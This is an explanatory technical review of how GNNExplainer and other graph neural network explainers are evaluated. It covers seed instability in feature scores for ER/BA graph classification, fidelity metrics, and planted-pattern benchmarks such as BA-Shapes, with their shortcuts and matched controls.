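- **Between graphs.** Scores for the same model differed more among BA graphs than among ER graphs. The GIN had the widest spread in both families, which Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov suggest may reflect its greater sensitivity to structure.
- **With depth.** Adding layers changed the scores, and the changes seemed larger for ER graphs.
- **With the size of the node vectors and the seed.** Either change could alter the scores substantially. Clustering was the only feature whose score stayed nearly the same throughout.

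The variation with the seed is the most troubling for anyone who wants to learn about the two graph families, because two models with the same architecture and depth, both perfectly accurate, could lead to different conclusions about which feature matters.

### Results for the randomised networks

The models also classified all the dk graphs correctly. For the airport network, which the paper covers in most detail, the scores varied more with depth than for ER and BA graphs.

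In the GCN with three or four layers, average neighbour degree and core number had high scores for 0k and 2k graphs, while degree had a lower score for 2k graphs. For 1k graphs, by contrast, the score for degree rose with depth, and the scores for average neighbour degree and core number fell. The same network could therefore appear to rely on different features depending on the class it predicted.

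Degree was important in the one-layer GIN. With more layers, its score dropped considerably for 1k and 2k graphs, and the score for neighbour degree tended to rise as the score for degree fell. For 1k graphs, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov saw the two scores move in opposite directions in all three architectures. This pattern is consistent with the two features being partly interchangeable.

Clustering scored higher for the airport graphs than for the ER and BA graphs, particularly for 2k graphs in the GCN and the GAT. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov attribute this to the 2k graphs' substantial clustering. Clustering coefficients of zero are also less common in the airport graphs. Even in the 0k graphs, about three quarters of the nodes should belong to a triangle, compared with 27% in the smaller ER graphs. In the GIN, however, clustering scored almost zero for all three classes at every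 depth. The treatment of zeros alone cannot explain this, because at least in the 0k graphs, most nodes have a nonzero clustering coefficient.

The 0k graphs are ER graphs, but their scores in the GCN depended more on depth than those of the ER graphs in the first task. This difference is not necessarily an error, because the model had to distinguish ER graphs from BA graphs in the first task and from rewired airport networks in this one, where other features may be more useful.

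Changing the seed or the size of the node vectors again changed the scores, for all four networks.

### Similar scores for different networks

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov were most surprised by how similar the scores were across the four networks. They averaged each feature's score over the networks and used the standard deviation to show how much the networks differed. With one layer, the deviations were small for all four features for the GAT on 0k graphs, the GCN on 1k graphs, and both the GAT and GCN on 2k graphs. For the one-layer GIN, they were small only for some features, such as clustering and core number.

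They had expected, with good reason, that different features would matter for such different networks. For example, the results of Orsini and colleagues suggest that average neighbour degree should be less useful for telling 1k from 2k graphs of the Internet than of the airport network.

The similarity could mean that the scores reflect the architecture or the explainer more than the differences between the classes. But the comparison is qualitative and covers only four networks. The scores would also look alike, whatever the models had learned, if they stayed fairly close to their common starting value. Running GNNExplainer on models with random, untrained weights would help show how much of the pattern depends on training.

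### Conclusions and gaps in the design

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that GNNExplainer does not give a general explanation of how GNNs classify networks without characteristic subgraphs, even within a single architecture. They accept that it can show, to some extent, which features matter to one particular model. They consider some variation with depth and vector size normal, but write that the sometimes extreme variation with the seed should not occur. The variation with the seed could come from differences between the trained models, between runs of the explainer, or both, and their experiments do not distinguish these causes.

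The instability claim is the better supported of the two main findings. A few clear examples are enough to prove that scores can change while accuracy stays perfect. The claim that the scores disagree with theory is weaker, because it depends on degree being the feature a model should use.

The main comparisons include only one alternative seed, so they can't establish how often the scores change with the seed or by how much. The error bars in the seed comparison for ER and BA graphs show how scores differ between graphs within one model. Testing more graphs would make each model's average more precise, but it wouldn't show how much that average would change with another seed. Estimating that variation requires training many models that differ only in their seed.

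The study also tests only one explainer, GNNExplainer. PyG's documentation includes an example of integrated gradients with the same setting, which scores each feature at each node. Running integrated gradients on the same trained models could have shown whether the instability is specific to GNNExplainer.

There is no comparison with random scores and no measure of faithfulness. Schnake and colleagues included both in their experiment with 20-node graphs, so they could show that GNNExplainer's edge scores were better than chance. PyG has a built-in function that calculates an explanation's unfaithfulness. Without such a test, two different sets of scores could each accurately describe a different model, or neither could be accurate.

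The paper presents the importances mainly as plots, with few numbers in the text, so it is difficult to judge effect sizes or compare them with later work. It also omits the number of ER and BA graphs and the explainer's settings, though Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov have published their code. The settings matter because the near-zero clustering scores in the GIN would be hard to obtain with PyG's default 100 steps, which suggests that they used other values. There appears to be no published replication or reply as of October 2026.

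## Why the explanations vary and what the right answer would be

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov found that the feature scores of perfectly accurate models could change when only the random seed changed, and that degree often did not rank first. Three explanations are possible, and more than one may apply:

- **The models differ.** Each seed produces a model that uses different features, and GNNExplainer describes each model correctly.
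- **The explainer is unstable.** GNNExplainer's search ends in a different place each time, even for one fixed model.
- **The expectation was wrong.** Degree did not have to be the most important feature, so a low score for it is not an error.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov suggest that the explanations may vary because the models differ or because the explainer is unstable, and they don't decide between the two. They don't question the expectation, which bears on why the explanations don't match theory rather than why they vary.

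### Equally accurate models that use different features

Different models can fit the same data equally well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001 and, according to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), noted that feature scores varied between such models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models that perform similarly and predict the same class for an input, but base the prediction on different features. Graph-family classification is prone to this because degree and average neighbour degree can partly replace each other as inputs.

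*Learning Mechanically Driven Emergent Behavior with Message Passing Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar case, in which GNNExplainer highlighted different features in ten models that differed only in their initial weights. The researchers concluded that each model had learned different features, but an unstable explainer could have produced the same result.

*GRAFT* (2026) measures agreement between the input features selected for models trained from different seeds. The Jaccard index was 0.90 for a GCN on the citation network Cora and 1.00 for a GIN on the Squirrel dataset, but only 0.11 for a GAT on CiteSeer, another citation network. Stability alone is not evidence of a good explanation. Choosing the most frequent features gives an index of 1.00 because it ignores the model.

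Self-interpretable GNNs, which produce an explanation along with each prediction, also give inconsistent explanations when trained from different seeds. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trace this to redundancy: the training objective does too little to keep explanations small, so they include parts of the graph that the prediction does not need. Combining several models reduced the problem.

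### One model with several explanations

In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) ran each explainer with three seeds on the same trained GNN and compared the ten highest-scoring edges using the Jaccard index. In a separate test, they compared the explanations of a GCN with those of a GAT, a GIN and a GraphSAGE network.

The table shows averages of their results for GNNExplainer and for RCExplainer, the most stable method they tested. The "chance" column is a rough estimate of the agreement between two random choices of ten edges, based on the average number of edges per graph.

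| Dataset | Edges per graph | Chance | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Mutag | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
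| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

GNNExplainer did better than chance on every dataset, but two runs on the same IMDB-B model shared only about three of their ten edges. Its explanations of different architectures agreed almost as well as repeated explanations of one model. Anyone who compared only architectures might therefore think the models caused variation that came from GNNExplainer itself. With RCExplainer, changing the architecture clearly affected the explanations more than changing the seed did.

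These figures may exaggerate the instability. If only three edges strongly affect a model's prediction, an explainer that must return ten will fill the other seven places with edges that hardly matter, and these can change freely. Tai et al. (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, fed explanations back into self-interpretable models and found that the second explanation differed from the first mainly in its unimportant parts. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) likewise reports that important edges stay relatively stable. Kosan and colleagues also found that the quality of the explanations hardly changed between seeds, and concluded that several similarly good explanations exist.

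Changing the explainer can reduce the variation. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) adds a requirement that the model's internal vectors for the explanation match those for the original graph. Over five runs of GNNExplainer on Tree-Grid, a synthetic benchmark, the average distance between the sets of top six edges was 4.39 without this requirement and 2.13 with it. PGExplainer's average distance was 1.38 without it and only 0.13 with it.

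Researchers still do not routinely repeat runs. Each main curve in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) comes from a single run, and a separate test on 20 graphs per dataset gives only the order of magnitude of the variation between random seeds.

All these tests of repeated runs concern edges, whereas Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov averaged each feature's score over all nodes. If GNNExplainer's random starting values cause errors that are independent across 300 nodes, averaging reduces those errors by a factor of about 17. Large changes in the averages are then more likely to come from differences between models, unless the search sometimes settles on a different solution for a whole feature. Checking this would still require running the explainer twice on the same model.

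### Whether degree should rank first

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to rank first because ER and BA graphs have different degree distributions, but a model need not rely on degree, since other inputs also separate the families. For example, a model could classify nearly every graph correctly by checking whether the mean core number is above 3.35, halfway between the values for the two families. A faithful explainer should give degree a score near 0 for that model.

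This is an inference from calculated properties of the graphs, and nobody has established which features the trained models used. But it means that theory provides no single correct ranking. The correct ranking depends on the particular trained model, so 36 models could each have a different one.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) formalize a similar distinction in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. They call a task explainable if a small subgraph contains almost all the information about the true label, and a classifier explainable if a small subgraph contains almost all the information about its prediction. Neither property implies the other. For example, a classifier that always gives the same output is explainable even if the task isn't.

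They prove that the two kinds of explainability are linked for accurate classifiers, provided that any graph containing another graph's explanation has the same explanation. Hubs do not satisfy this condition, because a BA graph usually has several nodes with so many edges that any one of them would identify its family. The explanation is therefore not a unique subgraph, and the proof does not apply.

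Scores that vary for one fixed model are a problem even if the expected answer is wrong. The model computes the same function each time, so any change must come from the explainer. Several explanations may be equally good, but a user who sees only one could wrongly conclude that the other features do not matter.

### Experiments that would decide

**Vary one seed at a time.** An experimenter could train 20 models that differ only in their seed and run GNNExplainer ten times on each. If σ²ₘ is the variance due to the models and σ²ᵣ the variance between runs on the same model, the average scores of the models have variance

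$$\sigma_m^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{10}$$

Suppose the score for degree has a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs on one model, and the 20 averages have a standard deviation of 0.20. Run-to-run noise then accounts for only 0.00009 of the total variance of 0.04, so almost all the variation comes from the models. A large run-to-run standard deviation σᵣ would mean that the explainer is unstable and that a single run gives little information about any model.

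The thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) made this comparison outside graph learning. It used data from four online courses and counterfactual explanations, which are found by searching for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. Feature scores varied a lot across five model seeds. They varied much less across five explainer seeds, and hardly at all for two of the courses. The result may not carry over to GNNExplainer, which uses a different kind of search.

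Even if the scores vary mainly between models, the models might still use the same features. The explainer could be responding to harmless differences between them, such as the overall size of their weights.

Retraining without one feature, such as degree, would test whether a model needs it. If accuracy stays at 100%, as the calculations above suggest it would, a model can solve the task without degree, and theory does not imply that degree must rank first. If accuracy falls, degree contributes something that the other inputs do not replace.

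Retraining cannot show what the original model used, because it produces a new model. A GNN can also compute degrees from the edges, so the information is still available after the degree input is removed. Similarly, when Kosan and colleagues removed the explanation edges from the graphs and retrained, the new models often performed about as well as the originals.

One test moves a feature between classes while keeping the trained model fixed. The experimenter gives a BA graph the core numbers of an ER graph and leaves its edges and other inputs unchanged. If the prediction switches to ER, the model depends on core numbers. If it stays the same, either the model doesn't use core numbers or the edges and other inputs are enough to produce the same prediction.

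Four features have only 16 subsets, so the experimenter can test the effect of shuffling each subset and detect features that can substitute for one another. An explainer is wrong about the model if it gives a high score to a feature whose values do not affect the output in any combination with the other features.

However, shuffling can produce impossible inputs. About 234 nodes in the ER graph have core number 4, but only about 180 nodes in the BA graph have the four or more edges this requires. At least 54 nodes would therefore receive a core number greater than their degree, and this contradiction might change the prediction. Shuffling between 1k and 2k versions of the same network is less disruptive because each node has the same degree in both.

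The experimenter can compare GNNExplainer's scores with random ones. Four features can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the experimenter can shuffle them in every possible order and record how quickly accuracy falls. If GNNExplainer's order does no better than the average of the 24, its scores don't help rank the features. Untrained models would be another baseline.

An experimenter could set the weights by hand, building one model that averages the core numbers and another that counts nodes with at least 15 edges. Both would separate the families, but the correct explanation would be core number for the first and degree for the second. If GNNExplainer ranked the features the same way for both, it would be wrong about at least one. PyG gives a score of 0 to inputs that have no effect, so a more demanding test would give the minor features small weights instead of zero.

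### A test with known weights

Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, apply the hand-set approach to edges. Their model imitates label propagation, in which nodes without a label adopt the majority label of their neighbours. Known labels enter as the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and unlabelled nodes have (0, 0). One layer computes

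$$H_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)} X_u W\right), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A final step subtracts the second number in *H* from the first and applies a sigmoid function.

Suppose a node has three neighbours with the first label and one with the second. Their vectors add up to (3, 1), multiplying by *W* gives (2, −2), and ReLU leaves (2, 0). The probability of the majority label is then σ(2) = 0.88. Removing the edge to one of the three majority neighbours lowers it to 0.73, and removing two of these edges lowers it to 0.5 because the labels are then tied.

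Nerini and colleagues define an important subgraph as a set of edges whose removal brings the probability of the predicted class to 0.5 or below, when removing only some of them is not enough. In the example, any two of the three majority edges form such a set, so all three count as important and the fourth edge does not. This definition handles redundancy well because it does not force the benchmark to choose one of several equivalent explanations.

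They tested the explainers on ER graphs with 1,000 nodes and on three citation networks. In the ER graphs, they gave random labels to 80% of the nodes and rewired a third of the edges from labelled nodes to lead to nodes with the same label. They scored how well each explainer ranked important edges above the rest, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect ranking. Precision is the share of selected edges that are important, and recall is the share of important edges that the explainer selects.

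The table shows the average scores on the citation networks, before and after a correction:

| Explainer | Cora | PubMed | OGBN-ArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 99.1 → 99.5 | 99.1 → 99.1 | 95.3 → 95.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 99.5 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 92.1 → 96.9 |
| Deconvolution | 91.3 → 99.7 | 95.3 → 98.7 | 65.7 → 96.2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 99.4 → 100.0 | 98.9 → 100.0 | 97.5 → 99.2 |

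If an edge from node *s* to the target is unimportant, edges leading into *s* cannot matter by passing messages through that edge, so the correction lowers their scores. Most explainers had repeatedly scored such edges too high.

Some explainers also had numerical problems on dense graphs, where their scores clustered near 0. Multiplying all of the model's layer weights by the same positive factor does not change its classifications, but it substantially improved the scores of two explainers. So explanations of two models that make the same decisions can differ in quality.

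GNNExplainer did well here, which is evidence against dismissing it altogether. But Nerini and colleagues ran it for 10,000 steps, rather than PyG's default of 100, because its performance improved with more steps. Their benchmark also covers edge scores for classifying single nodes, and they leave graph-level tasks to future work. In *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, Monti, Bajardi and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach for feature scores, which is closer to what a test of graph-family classifiers needs.

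### Fidelity scores and deleted edges

Most trained models do not have weights that a person can interpret, so researchers often test an explanation by deleting parts of the graph. The resulting measures are called fidelity scores. If *S* is the explanation of graph *G*, and *P*(*y* | *G*) is the probability the model gives to class *y*, the usual scores are averages over many graphs of

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G \setminus S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid S)$$

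Fid₊ is the drop in the predicted probability when the explanation is removed from the graph, and should be high. Fid₋ is the drop when only the explanation is kept, and should be close to 0. For example, if the probability is 0.99 for the full graph, 0.60 without the explanation and 0.95 for the explanation alone, Fid₊ is 0.39 and Fid₋ is 0.04. Some researchers combine them into Fid_Δ = Fid₊ − Fid₋, which is 0.35 here.

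Both scores assume that the model gives meaningful outputs for the reduced graphs. This may be false for a BA graph that loses its hub. Suppose the explanation consists of the 50 edges of the largest hub, and we delete them all. By the attachment rule, about a quarter of the hub's neighbours should have exactly three edges, so around 12 nodes drop to degree 2.

| Property | BA graph | After losing the hub's edges | ER graph |
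|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 891 | 841 | 891 |
| Mean degree | 5.94 | 5.61 | 5.94 |
| Nodes with degree below 3 | 0, rarely 1 or more | about 13 | about 19 |
| Nodes with degree 15 or more | about 15 | about 14 | 0 or 1 |
| Mean squared degree | about 70 | about 59 | about 41 |
| Connected | always | never | about 45% of graphs |

The reduced graph belongs to neither family. It still has many large hubs, but it also has an isolated node and several nodes of degree 2, which are typical of ER graphs. It has 841 edges, which no training graph had.

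A change in the edge count alone can distort Fid₊. Every training graph had a mean degree of 5.94, so a model could give mean degree any weight and compensate elsewhere. Suppose the weight is 10 and the model assigns the original graph a 99% probability of being BA. If the mean degree falls by 0.33, the log-odds fall by 3.3 and the probability drops to about 78%. Fid₊ is then 0.21 even if the model never used the hub.

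This assumes we recompute the input features after deleting the edges. If we keep the old features, the hub has an input degree of 50 but no edges, which is also unlike anything in the training data. The problem is worse for Fid₋, because keeping only the hub's edges leaves 249 nodes isolated.

*GInX-Eval* shows that faithfulness scores can be misleading. On BA-2Motifs, a set of BA graphs with planted patterns, random edge scores received the highest faithfulness score. On another dataset, reversing the reference explanation gave the best result.

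Its remedy is to let the model adapt to the reduced graphs:

1. Delete a fraction *t* of the highest-scoring edges from every training and test graph.
2. Train the existing model further on the reduced training graphs.
3. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy.
4. Repeat for other values of *t*.

If accuracy falls even after the extra training, the deleted edges contained information that the remaining graph could not replace. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more credit for early drops in accuracy:

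$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big)$$

EdgeRank is 0.5 if accuracy falls from 100% to 50% once the first tenth of the edges is removed, but 0.1 if the same fall happens only after 80% to 90% of the edges have been removed. By these measures, many explainers did no better than random scores, though GNNExplainer generally did better than gradient-based methods.

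The extra training also changes the model being explained. In the hub example, an adapted model could still recognise BA graphs by their other hubs, so the GInX score would stay close to 0 even if the original model had relied on the deleted hub. *GInX-Eval* acknowledges that correlated edges can delay the drop in accuracy. The deletions may also reveal the class if the explainer selects a different pattern of edges in each family.

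Zheng and colleagues avoid retraining, since an evaluator may have no access to the model's weights. Their robust fidelity measures delete only a random part of the explanation, or keep the explanation with a random part of the remaining graph, so the altered graphs stay closer to the training data. For instance, deleting five of the hub's 50 edges reduces the edge count from 891 to 886, whereas deleting all 50 reduces it to 841.

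In the ER–BA test, though, even a count of 886 edges never occurs in the training data. An evaluator could avoid this by moving edges instead of deleting them, which keeps the total at 891. For 1k graphs, edge swaps would also preserve every node's degree and produce another member of the same class.

A bad explanation may still get a good fidelity score. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* shows that self-explainable GNNs can predict optimally while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels, and that most faithfulness metrics can miss this. Setting the weights by hand avoids the problem because the experimenter then knows which computation the explanation should describe.

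## Random graphs as the background for planted patterns

Setting a model's weights by hand works only for very simple models. For an ordinary trained model, the experimenter can use the planted-pattern design from the first section, where the edges of the planted subgraph are the reference answer.

### Scoring edges against the pattern

Suppose the triangle A, B, C in the five-node graph from the first section is the planted pattern, and an explainer returns these scores:

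| Edge | Score | In the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.9 | yes |
| A–D | 0.8 | no |
| A–C | 0.7 | yes |
| B–C | 0.6 | yes |
| D–E | 0.1 | no |

A common measure is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every pattern edge is paired with every edge outside the pattern, ROC AUC is the share of pairs in which the pattern edge scores higher. Here there are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. A–B scores higher in both of its pairs, while A–C and B–C each score above D–E but below A–D, so the ROC AUC is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

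The area under the precision–recall curve (PR AUC) is lower when more wrong edges rank near the top. We can estimate it by averaging the precision at the rank of each pattern edge. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the estimate is 0.81.

ROC AUC and average precision diverge when the pattern is a small part of the graph. For example, a house with six edges might sit in a neighbourhood of 100 edges, and an explainer might rank six wrong edges first and the house edges next. Each house edge then ranks above 88 of the 94 other edges, so the ROC AUC is 0.94. The average precision is only 0.35, and a user who looked at the top six edges would see none of the house's edges.

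### BA-Shapes and its relatives

Ying and colleagues introduced four datasets of this kind together with GNNExplainer. The best known is BA-Shapes, a single graph built in three steps:

1. Generate a BA graph with 300 nodes.
2. Attach 80 houses of five nodes each to randomly selected nodes of this base graph.
3. Add 0.1*N* random edges as noise, which means 70 edges if *N* counts all 700 nodes.

The model has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as not part of one. The reference explanation for a node in a house is that house.

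The other three datasets vary the base graph, the pattern or the node features. In BA-2motifs, introduced later with PGExplainer, the task is to classify whole graphs instead of single nodes.

| Dataset | Base | Pattern | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | BA graph | 80 houses | 4 node roles |
| BA-Community | two BA-Shapes graphs joined, with normally distributed node features | houses | 8, from the role and the community |
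| Tree-Cycles | balanced binary tree with 8 levels | 80 cycles of six nodes | in a cycle or not |
| Tree-Grid | the same tree | 80 grids of 3 × 3 nodes | in a grid or not |
| BA-2motifs | 1,000 separate BA graphs | one house or one five-node cycle per graph | which pattern the graph contains |

In BA-2motifs, the house motif has six edges and the five-node cycle has five. If the base graphs all have the same number of nodes and edges, the total edge count reveals the class, as it did for the 20-node graphs of Schnake and colleagues.

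Ying and colleagues treated the pattern edges as the correct answers and compared GNNExplainer with gradients and with the attention weights of a GAT. GNNExplainer's accuracy was 17.1% higher on average, and up to 43.0% higher on Tree-Grid. They set the size of each explanation to the size of the planted pattern, which would be unknown in practice.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* retested GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. Its ROC AUC for house nodes was again very high, but the other measures were much lower:

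| Nodes explained | ROC AUC | PR AUC | Pattern edges found in the top 6 | Pattern edges found in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 65% | 98% |
| Middle of a house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 51% | 82% |
| Bottom of a house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 57% | 75% |
| In a cycle | 0.71 | 0.55 | 52% | 97% |

When the explainer selected 20 edges, it found most of the pattern, but at least 14 of those edges were wrong. When it selected six, it missed between a third and a half of the pattern.

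The retest also ran the model on the shortened explanations alone. For the top nodes of houses, keeping only six edges changed the predicted label in 66% of cases. Over the whole BA-Shapes dataset, the label changed in 19% of cases for GNNExplainer, 18% for PGExplainer and 39% for CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for small deletions that change the prediction. An explanation can therefore overlap heavily with the house and still not preserve the prediction it is supposed to explain.

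### What the base graph gives away

The choice of base graph affects how much the model has to learn. Suppose the base of BA-Shapes has *m* = 5, so every added node starts with five edges. A house node has two or three edges, plus one if it connects the house to the base, so it has at most four before the random edges are added. In the base, only the few starting nodes can have fewer than five. A rule that selects nodes with degree below 5 would therefore find nearly every house node without using the house's shape.

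The model can also distinguish the roles by degree. Middle nodes have degree 3. Top and bottom nodes both have degree 2, but the degrees of a top node's neighbours sum to 3 + 3 = 6, and those of a bottom node's neighbours sum to 3 + 2 = 5. The connecting edges and the noise change these numbers for some nodes, but two summing layers are enough to identify the roles of most nodes.

Tree-Cycles has a similar weakness. Before cycles are attached, every tree node except the root has degree 1 or 3, while five of the six nodes in an attached cycle have degree 2.

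Replacing the BA base with an ER graph removes the hubs, but the houses may still be identifiable by degree. An ER graph with as many edges as the *m* = 5 base has a mean degree of 9.8, and only about 3% of its nodes have fewer than five edges, so houses would still stand out. If its mean degree were 2.6, the average for a house node including the connecting edge, about 61% of the base nodes would have between two and four edges. The houses would then be hard to locate from degree alone. However, about 7% of the base nodes would have no edges within the base.

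The right base also depends on the pattern. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, planted stars in ER graphs because a BA graph might contain stars of its own. Their study compares twelve explainers on eight GNN architectures and six datasets:

| Dataset | Base | What the model must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | BA | whether the graph contains a 3 × 3 grid |
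| Grid-House | BA | whether it contains both a grid and a house, or only one of them |
| Stars | ER | whether it contains one star, two, or at least three |
| House-Color | BA with coloured nodes | whether the one single-coloured house is blue or green |
| Shapes | BA | a node's role, as in BA-Shapes |
| Infection | directed ER | how far a node is from the nearest infected node |

(According to the paper, each star has 16 nodes and each graph in Stars has 30 to 50 nodes in total. Both cannot be true of a graph with four stars, which would need at least 64.)

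An ER base avoids accidental stars, but it makes the planted ones easy to count. The centre of a 16-node star has at least 15 edges, far more than most nodes in a small, sparse ER graph. A model could count high-degree nodes and ignore the rest of each star.

In Grid, Longa and colleagues matched the two classes in number of nodes (15 to 30) but not in number of edges. They state that the base graphs contain no squares, which is guaranteed only for *m* = 1, when a BA graph is a tree. A tree with *n* nodes has *n* − 1 edges. A graph of the same size with a grid has *n* − 10 edges in the base, 12 in the grid and at least one joining them, for a total of at least *n* + 3. The mean degree is therefore below 2 without a grid and above 2 with one, so a model could classify every graph correctly from this difference alone, without detecting any squares.

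Longa and colleagues analysed only models with a training accuracy of at least 95%. GraphSAGE (with averaging) and GAT did not reach this level on Grid, Grid-House or Stars, which have no informative node features. A likely reason is that averaging fails when the inputs are identical, as it did in the experiments of Dehmamy and colleagues. Both architectures reached 95% on House-Color, where the nodes have colours.

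### A matched control

A better design gives the negative class an insertion as well. Cosmo, Bronstein and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Kernel Neural Networks*, generated their graphs in pairs:

1. Generate an ER graph in which each pair of nodes has an edge with probability 0.1.
2. For the positive graph, add the pattern and join each ER node to each pattern node with probability 0.02.
3. For the negative graph, take the same ER graph and repeat step 2 with a random graph that has as many nodes and edges as the pattern.

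They made 1,000 such pairs for each of five patterns, with 30 to 50 nodes per graph.

If the ER graph has 40 nodes and the pattern is a ring of six, both graphs in a pair have 46 nodes. They share the same background of about 78 edges, and each has six inserted edges and about five connecting edges. The number of connecting edges varies by chance, independently of the class. This removes the shortcut in Grid, because neither the size of a graph nor its mean degree predicts the label. The background cannot predict it either, since each ER graph appears once in each class.

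The control does not match the degrees inside the insertion. The squared degrees in a six-node ring add up to 24, compared with about 29 on average for a random graph with six nodes and six edges. Over the whole graph, this difference is tiny next to the variation between backgrounds, but a model that computes on small neighbourhoods might still use it.

Edge swaps could remove this difference too. The hexagon and the two triangles from the section on randomisation have identical degrees, so one could serve as the control for the other if the model's inputs or architecture let it tell them apart. Only one other simple graph has the same degrees as the house. It joins two nodes to each of the remaining three and contains no triangle. To separate houses from this graph, a model would need more than the degrees of the inserted nodes, although the degrees of those nodes' neighbours would still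 differ.

Some patterns have no useful control of this kind. Three nodes with three edges always form a triangle, so the control for a triangle would be another triangle. Even for a ring of six nodes, about 1.2% of the random graphs with six nodes and six edges are also rings of six, so about 12 of 1,000 negative graphs would contain the pattern unless the generator rejected them.

A matched control is also a weaker check on the explainer than on the model. The ring's six edges fill 40% of the possible pairs among its six nodes, compared with 10% in the background, so an explainer that always highlighted the densest part of a graph would often find the ring in the positive graph, whatever the model had learned. Comparing the explainer's scores on both graphs of a pair would help to detect this, because the negative graph contains an equally dense insertion.

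Cosmo and colleagues' model learns small graphs as part of its weights and compares them with the neighbourhood of each node. Instead of using their pairs to test a separate explainer, they inspected these learned graphs by eye and judged that they closely resembled the planted patterns, with a few missing or misplaced edges.

### When the model uses something else

Even with a matched control, the reference explanation shows what determines the label, which may not be what the model uses, as Faber and colleagues (2021) warned in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. A model can instead use only part of the pattern, rely on the rest of the graph, or treat the absence of a pattern as evidence.

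Part of the planted pattern is often enough to distinguish the classes. Longa and colleagues point out that a single square does so in Grid. An explainer that correctly returned one square would find only 4 of the grid's 12 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.33.

A network with too few layers can also leave part of the pattern unused. In a two-layer summing network with the same input at every node, the vector for the node at the top of a house's roof depends only on its own edges and those of its neighbours, the middle nodes. The edge along the bottom of the house would affect that vector only if there were a third layer. A perfect explainer of this model could not give the bottom edge a meaningful score, and would lose points for leaving it out.

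*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* measured how uncertain a three-layer GCN was when it received only the house, only the node in question, or the node's whole neighbourhood within three steps. The table gives the average entropy of its predictions, where lower values mean less uncertainty:

| Input | Top nodes | Middle nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
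| Whole neighbourhood | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the house left barely less uncertainty than the node alone. For middle nodes, it left slightly more than the whole neighbourhood. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the maximum for four classes is 1.39, so the model's predictions for top nodes were close to uniform even with its normal input. Such a model is poorly suited to testing explainers, which is another problem that Faber and colleagues raised.

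Longa and colleagues found models that clearly relied on more than the pattern. They gave models trained on Stars the planted stars without the ER background. Every model chose the class for three or more stars, whether the input had one, two, three or four. For graphs with one or two stars, an explainer that returned exactly the planted stars would match the reference perfectly, but the model would misclassify that explanation.

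This means that the reference and the fidelity scores from the previous section can contradict each other even when the experimenter has planted the answer. The models may still have counted stars correctly. Their training data contained no graphs without a background, and these models sum the node vectors, so removing nodes changes the total.

The reference can also be too coarse to distinguish between explanations. For one GIN trained on Stars, one explainer gave the centre of each star the highest score, and another gave it the lowest. Their agreement with the reference was nearly the same because all nodes of a star are labelled as equally important.

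The third possibility is that a model detects evidence of one class and predicts the other by default, which Longa and colleagues call laziness. In Grid-House, a model can detect a grid together with a house and predict the negative class whenever either is missing. Explanations that matched the planted patterns tended to have high fidelity for the positive class. For the negative class, explanations that matched the single pattern had low fidelity, and the most faithful ones included part of the BA background.

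House-Color is a fairer test because its classes differ only in whether the single-coloured house is blue or green, but no combination of model and explainer scored well on both classes. Some models seemed to have learned to recognise blue houses and others green ones. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the explainers, but it is consistent with a model recognising one colour and treating the other as the default.

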